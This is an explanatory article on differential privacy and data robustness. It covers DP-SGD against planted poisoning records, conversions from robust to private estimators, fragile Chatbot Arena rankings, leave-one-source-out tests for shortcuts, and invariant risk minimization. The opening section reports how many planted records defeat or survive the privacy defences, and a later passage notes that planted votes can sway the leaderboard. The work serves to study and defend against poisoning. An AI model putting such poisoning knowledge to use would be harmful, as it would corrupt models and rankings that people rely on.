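| 6 | 17% | 2% | 1% |
| 67 | 99% | 4% | 2% |
| 673 | almost 100% | 55% | 50% |
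| 3,367 | 100% | 97% | 99% |

With 67 planted records, accuracy on clean texts was about 96% with ordinary fine-tuning, 94% at ε = 8 and 90% at ε = 1.

Waheed and colleagues say this pattern follows the group bound, and protection does fade as the number of planted records grows. But the bound cannot explain why the defence worked against 67 records. It already allows a factor of e^67 at ε = 1 and e^536 at ε = 8, yet the attack failed almost equally often at both. They also offer a more convincing explanation, that clipping and noise suppress a small set of outliers, whereas thousands of records that push the model in the same direction form a subpopulation that DP-SGD can learn. By the same reasoning, a defence that suppresses 67 planted records may also suppress 67 genuine examples of a rare type.

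The results may not carry over to other models. Waheed and colleagues cite research in which private models were easier to poison than ordinary ones, because privacy and poisoning reduced accuracy on the same records.

### Private estimates and outlier-resistant estimates

Statisticians studied insensitivity to bad records long before differential privacy existed. In robust statistics, an estimator should stay accurate even if some records are badly wrong. *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* (Dwork and Lei, 2008) showed that robust estimators are good starting points for private ones.

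Suppose a dataset holds the heights of 1,001 people, with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm, and someone types 17,000 instead of 170. The mean rises by almost 17 cm. The median moves at most to the next person's height, typically about 0.03 cm away.

The median is robust here, but it does not satisfy DP. If 501 people are 150 cm tall and 500 are 190 cm tall, changing one record can move the median by 40 cm. *Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out two differences between robustness and privacy. Robustness guarantees make sense only under assumptions about the distribution of the clean data, while privacy must hold for every dataset. Privacy also requires insensitivity to ordinary records, not just to outliers.

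Dwork and Lei's method, propose-test-release, checks privately whether a dataset is well behaved. For the heights, it could divide the scale into cells 1 cm wide and count how many records would have to change to move the median out of its cell. If the median is in the middle of a cell, the count is about 20 for the ordinary dataset but can be as low as one for the split dataset. The algorithm adds noise to the count. If the noisy count is large enough, it publishes the median with noise proportional to the cell width. Otherwise it repeats the test with the cells shifted by half their width, and if that fails too, it returns "No Reply".

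*Robustness Implies Privacy in Statistical Estimation* (Hopkins, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) and *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) independently present a more general conversion from robust estimators to private algorithms. For every possible answer, the algorithm finds the count, which is the smallest number of records that would have to change for the robust estimator to give that answer. In Asi and colleagues' version, it then picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to e^(−ε·count/2). Changing one record changes every count by at most one, so the algorithm satisfies DP with the chosen ε and δ = 0.

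For the ordinary heights, an answer half a centimetre from the median has a count of about 20. At ε = 1, it is 0.005% as likely as the median. The same conversion would not work with the mean, because changing a single record can move the mean anywhere. Every answer would have a count of at most one, and the algorithm would choose almost at random.

The conversion requires a more robust estimator when there are more quantities to estimate. The estimator has to withstand roughly d·log(R)/ε corrupted records, where d is the number of quantities and R is the range of possible answers. For ε = 1 and R = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about seven records for one quantity and 700 for a hundred. Asi and colleagues prove that the conversion is close to the best possible when d is small. In that case, the smallest error a private estimator can achieve is about the same as the smallest error a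 robust estimator can achieve with 1/ε corrupted records, apart from logarithmic factors.

Conversely, group privacy makes an accurate private estimator robust to about 1/ε changed records. Robustness to a fixed share of the data requires more. If an attacker changes 500 of 10,000 records and ε = 0.1, group privacy lets the probability of a bad answer grow by a factor of up to e^50. The estimator is still reliable if that probability started far below e^(−50), an observation Hopkins and colleagues credit to earlier work. They add that the best slow private estimators often fail this rarely, but most fast ones fail more often.

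Finding the counts is generally impractical, but Hopkins and colleagues give efficient methods for some problems. Their method for estimating the mean of a d-dimensional normal distribution with known spread to within α needs about d/α² + d/(αε) + d·log(R)/ε records. With d = 100, α = 0.1, R = 1,000 and ε = 1, the three terms are 10,000, 1,000 and 700, so privacy increases the number of records needed by less than a fifth. At ε = 0.1, the total is 2.7 times the number needed without privacy. *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (2026) shows that the conversion also works for properties of the dataset itself, such as the mean of its records.

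The factor d alone would make the conversion in these theorems impractical for training neural networks, which can have billions of weights.

### Dropping a handful of records

For a particular dataset, a researcher can measure directly how much a result depends on a few records. Dropping every small subset in turn would take too long, so *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2020) uses an approximation. It gives each record a weight of 1 and calculates how fast the result changes as that weight falls. The sum of the largest effects in one direction predicts how much the result would change if those records were dropped together. The researcher can then check the prediction by dropping them and recalculating the result.

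Suppose 1,000 households in an aid programme gain one unit of income on average, but ten of them gain 150 units each. The approximation predicts that dropping those ten changes the average from 1 to −0.49. The exact value is −0.51, since the other 990 households lose about half a unit each. The standard error of the original average is about 0.47, so the gain would be statistically significant in a conventional test even though it depends on 1% of the households.

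Broderick and colleagues found that dropping less than 1% of the data could reverse some results of well-known economics studies, even when the standard errors were small. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) explains that the approximation is most accurate for small subsets because it is based on the effect of small changes to the weights.

Huang, Shen and colleagues applied this method to rankings of language models in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025). On sites such as Chatbot Arena, people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and the difference between two scores determines each model's chance of winning. The table shows how many votes or games were enough to change first place.

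| Ranking | Dropped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Professional basketball (NBA) | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, human votes | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Webdev Arena, human votes | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena, human votes | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

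Dropping three votes from Chatbot Arena also changed which models were in the top five. Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-bench was more stable because it used expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions.

In the two decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, one version of GPT-4 lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing those votes moved it from second place to first, ahead of another version of GPT-4. Unexpected results have the most influence on the scores. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss pulls its score down nine times as hard as a win pulls it up.

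The ranking changed because the top two scores were so close that two votes could reverse their order while barely changing the scores. One record can likewise change which way a percentage rounds. A learned concept may also be stable in most respects while a few records determine the outcome of a borderline case.

The method can show that a result is fragile, but it cannot prove that a result is stable. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that its approximation may miss an influential subset. It also considers only deletions from one dataset, whereas DP covers replacements in every dataset. Planted votes are a separate danger. Huang and colleagues cite a finding that a few hundred among 1.7 million could significantly change the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

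### A sequence, a person or a source

The choice of unit matters when a dataset contains duplicates. If it has 50 copies of a text, removing one changes practically nothing, so a model can memorize the text without depending much on any single copy. Removing duplicates before training solves this problem for exact copies, but not for paraphrases or for a claim that many authors repeat.

User-level DP treats everything one person contributed as a single record. Training commonly achieves this by combining each person's gradients and then clipping the total to length C. Someone with 500 photographs then has the same maximum influence on a training step as someone with one.

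User-level DP needs more noise than record-level DP because it protects all of a person's records together. Suppose 2,000 people contribute 500 photographs each, and a private algorithm publishes the average brightness of all million photographs. Guaranteeing the same ε per person instead of per photograph takes 500 times as much noise. If the designer cannot tell who is behind each account, user-level DP protects accounts rather than people, so an attacker with 250 accounts still counts as 250 separate users.

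A source, such as a website, a hospital or a camera, is a still larger unit. Strong DP for whole sources is often impractical because there are too few of them. If five hospitals each contributed a value between 0 and 1, the noise added to their average at ε = 1 would have a standard deviation of 0.28. But a researcher can leave out one hospital at a time and retrain without adding any noise.

This test can find shortcuts that leaving out one record at a time would miss. Suppose ten clinics each contribute 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia, and one clinic stamps the letter P on its pneumonia images. A classifier learns to use the letter for that clinic's images, which it always classifies correctly, and the appearance of the lungs for the other clinics' images, which it classifies correctly 80% of the time.

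If the researcher leaves out one stamped X-ray, retrains the classifier and tests it on that image, the classifier still gets the right answer, because 499 other stamped images remain in training. Repeating this for every X-ray gives an accuracy of 100% at the clinic with the stamp and 82% overall. If the researcher leaves out the whole clinic, the training data no longer contains the stamp, and the classifier has to rely on the lungs. Its accuracy on that clinic's images falls to about 80%, which exposes the shortcut. The tag on the horse photographs would be just as easy to find if all the tagged pictures came from one photographer.

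Leaving out one source cannot expose a shortcut that every source shares. If two clinics stamp their images, the researcher has to leave out both. A drop in accuracy also doesn't prove that the classifier relied on a shortcut. If only one clinic treats a certain tropical infection, a classifier trained without that clinic will do worse on its images because it never learned to recognize the infection.

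### Features that stay stable across environments

Invariant risk minimization (Arjovsky et al., 2019) makes a similar comparison during training. It groups records into environments by the conditions they were collected under, then looks for features on which the same classifier works best in every environment.

The best-known test in "Invariant Risk Minimization" used coloured handwritten digits in two classes. The shape of a digit indicated the right label 75% of the time in every environment. Colour indicated it 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. Because colour was right 85% of the time across the training data, an ordinary network relied on it. That network's test accuracy was about 17%, compared with about 67% for one trained with invariant risk minimization. Differential privacy for single images would not have ruled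 out the colour rule, since thousands of images supported it.

The method works only if the unstable features are more reliable in some training environments than in others. If colour had matched the label 85% of the time in both environments, it would have looked as stable as shape and more accurate. Rosenfeld and colleagues later showed that even linear models may need more environments than there are unstable features. They also showed that in nonlinear models the method can fail badly when new data differ enough from the training data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared many methods of this kind on image datasets and found that carefully tuned ordinary training did about as well.

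Stability across environments can also make a model less sensitive to single records. In 2020, Tople and colleagues studied models that predict an outcome only from its direct causes, whose relation to the outcome stays the same when other conditions change. They proved that, under their assumptions, such a model has a stronger DP guarantee than one based on correlations with the same amount of noise. An unusual record still tends to fit the causal rule, so adding it changes the model less. In their experiments, attacks to identify training records were up to 80% accurate against ordinary models, but little better than guessing against causal ones.

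It is hard to know which features are causes. The result also does not hold in reverse, since a model can be insensitive to single records without relying on causes. For example, a classifier that predicts pneumonia from the letter P on X-rays is insensitive to any one X-ray, but the letter does not cause pneumonia.

### Natural latents over mixed sources

A theorem about natural latents gives a condition under which a concept from mixed data also holds within each source. Suppose the observations are two photographs of the same object, which is a car with some probability and an apple otherwise. The rule for computing the latent from the photographs stays the same when this probability changes. If the latent is approximately natural over the mixture, and its errors do not change as the probability changes slightly, it is also approximately natural over cars alone and over apples alone. Such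 a latent could represent redness as a single concept for both.

The redundancy part of the proof does not need the condition on changing mixtures. The redundancy error over the mixture is at least the weighted average of the errors in the separate sources. If the error over the mixture is 0.01 bits, the error in a source that makes up half the data is at most 0.02 bits, but the error in a source that makes up 1% could be a full bit.

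Mediation does need the condition. Suppose the latent records the colour of every car, but for apples it records only that they are apples. Apples are red or green with equal probability, so two photographs of the same apple share one bit of information that the latent leaves out. The mediation error is proportional to the share of apples in the mixture. If apples make up 1%, the error is only 0.01 bits and the latent looks almost natural, but it still fails the condition. If they make up half, the error is half a bit.

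A shortcut can still satisfy the condition. Suppose two websites put their logos on all their photographs, and the photographs from each site are otherwise unrelated. If both photographs in a pair come from the same site, the site's identity is a natural latent whatever the mix of sites, because either photograph reveals it and the two are independent once it is known. Within one site the latent is constant, so it satisfies both conditions there without carrying any information. If one site shows mostly horses, a classifier may still use its logo to recognize them. The theorem does not rule this out, but training without that site and then testing on its photographs could reveal the shortcut.
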